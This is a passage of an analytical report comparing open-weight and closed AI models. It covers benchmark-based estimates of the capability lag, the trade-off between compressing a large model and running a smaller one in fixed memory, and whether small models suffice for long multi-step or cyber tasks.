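An agent with unlimited hardware would still be some months behind the best closed models. Several of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on an older version of the Intelligence Index, and HeadTopics gives Raschka's results on the Progress Index.

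| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability (ECI) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability (ECI) | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, on release day | 2–6 months |

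Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. Raschka measures it on the day a model's weights come out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release day and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* instead averages the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model so far and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Counting a statistical tie as having caught up shortens the estimate.

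The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public, because developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. In mid-2026, open models reached the same scores as closed ones about 8 to 10 months later on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months later on public ones. Part of this difference may come from how the open models are hosted. Testers often send private questions to outside companies that run the models and promise not to keep the data, and a model scores lower than it should if the company has configured it badly.

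The gap also grew in October, when Artificial Analysis switched to a version of the Intelligence Index that gives 60 per cent of its weight to private tests or tests with hidden answers. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis does not count the two tests with the widest gaps as private. K3.1 Pro scores 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra, and 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers may have had little time to train for Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new, but HLE-Diamond is a revised version of an older exam.

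Models with similar average scores can also be far apart on a single test, as the newsletter Interconnects argues. Its author helps develop open models and expects them to stay closest to closed ones in coding, where public code and automatic checks provide plenty of training material. The October results partly support this. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of all models, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the best open model was 18 points behind on FrontierCode, a private test.

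### A compressed giant or a smaller model in the same memory?

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can either compress a large model heavily or run a smaller one at higher precision. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two on the same benchmark under the same conditions, but existing scores are enough to tell which is better in some cases.

| Memory | Larger model, compressed | Smaller model | Evidence |
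|---|---|---|---|
| ~30 GB | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 2 bits (284 before compression) | Qwen3.8 27B at 8 bits (303) | smaller model ahead even before compression |
| 120–160 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1-bit version | DeepSeek V4 Flash as released | each ahead on one test |
| ~600 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed like the 594 GB K3 (341 before compression) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 8 bits (324) | no direct test |
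| 770–860 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed like the 861 GB K3 (341 before compression) | Hy4 at 8 bits (327) | no direct test |

In the second row, the compressed model trails on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and leads on DeepSWE, but Unsloth and DeepSeek ran those tests separately. V4.1 Flash is also the newer model, which may explain its lead on DeepSWE.

At 600 GB, the smaller model, V4.1 Flash, looks like the better choice. K3.1 Pro starts only 17 points ahead of it, and about a fifth of K3's top predictions changed at that size. V4.1 Flash also reads far less data per token. At 860 GB the choice is less clear, because K3 kept about 90 per cent of its top predictions and the alternative is 14 points behind. An operator with one H200 node would have to test both.

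### Two readings of the evidence

Waiting for better small models may be nearly as good as owning a large machine. Small models have repeatedly reached scores that once needed a data centre, usually within a year. Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models. If a task's difficulty stays fixed, a model that fits on a gaming card should eventually be able to do it.

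The other reading is that the largest models keep an advantage on long, hard tasks, because small differences add up over many steps. If a science task had fifty steps that all had to succeed, K3.1 Pro's 34 per cent would correspond to a success rate of 97.9 per cent per step, and V4.1 Flash's 13 per cent to 96.0 per cent. A difference of two points per step would barely show in index averages, but it makes K3.1 Pro more than twice as likely to finish the task.

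Repeated attempts could cancel that advantage. V4.1 Flash would need about eight attempts on average to complete a task, and K3.1 Pro about three. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, V4.1 Flash would still cost less than a third as much per completed task at the host prices listed by Artificial Analysis ($0.18 per million tokens for V4.1 Flash and $1.54 for K3.1 Pro). These estimates assume that the agent can tell when it has succeeded and that each model is equally likely to succeed on every attempt. If V4.1 Flash can always do 13 per cent of the tasks and never the rest, repeated attempts would not help.

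Which reading applies depends on whether the task gets harder over time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which fits on one H200 node, could turn security fixes for Firefox that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A model six months behind in cyber ability can evidently still do serious damage. But defenders can also use the newest closed models, so an agent competing with them would need more and more ability over time.
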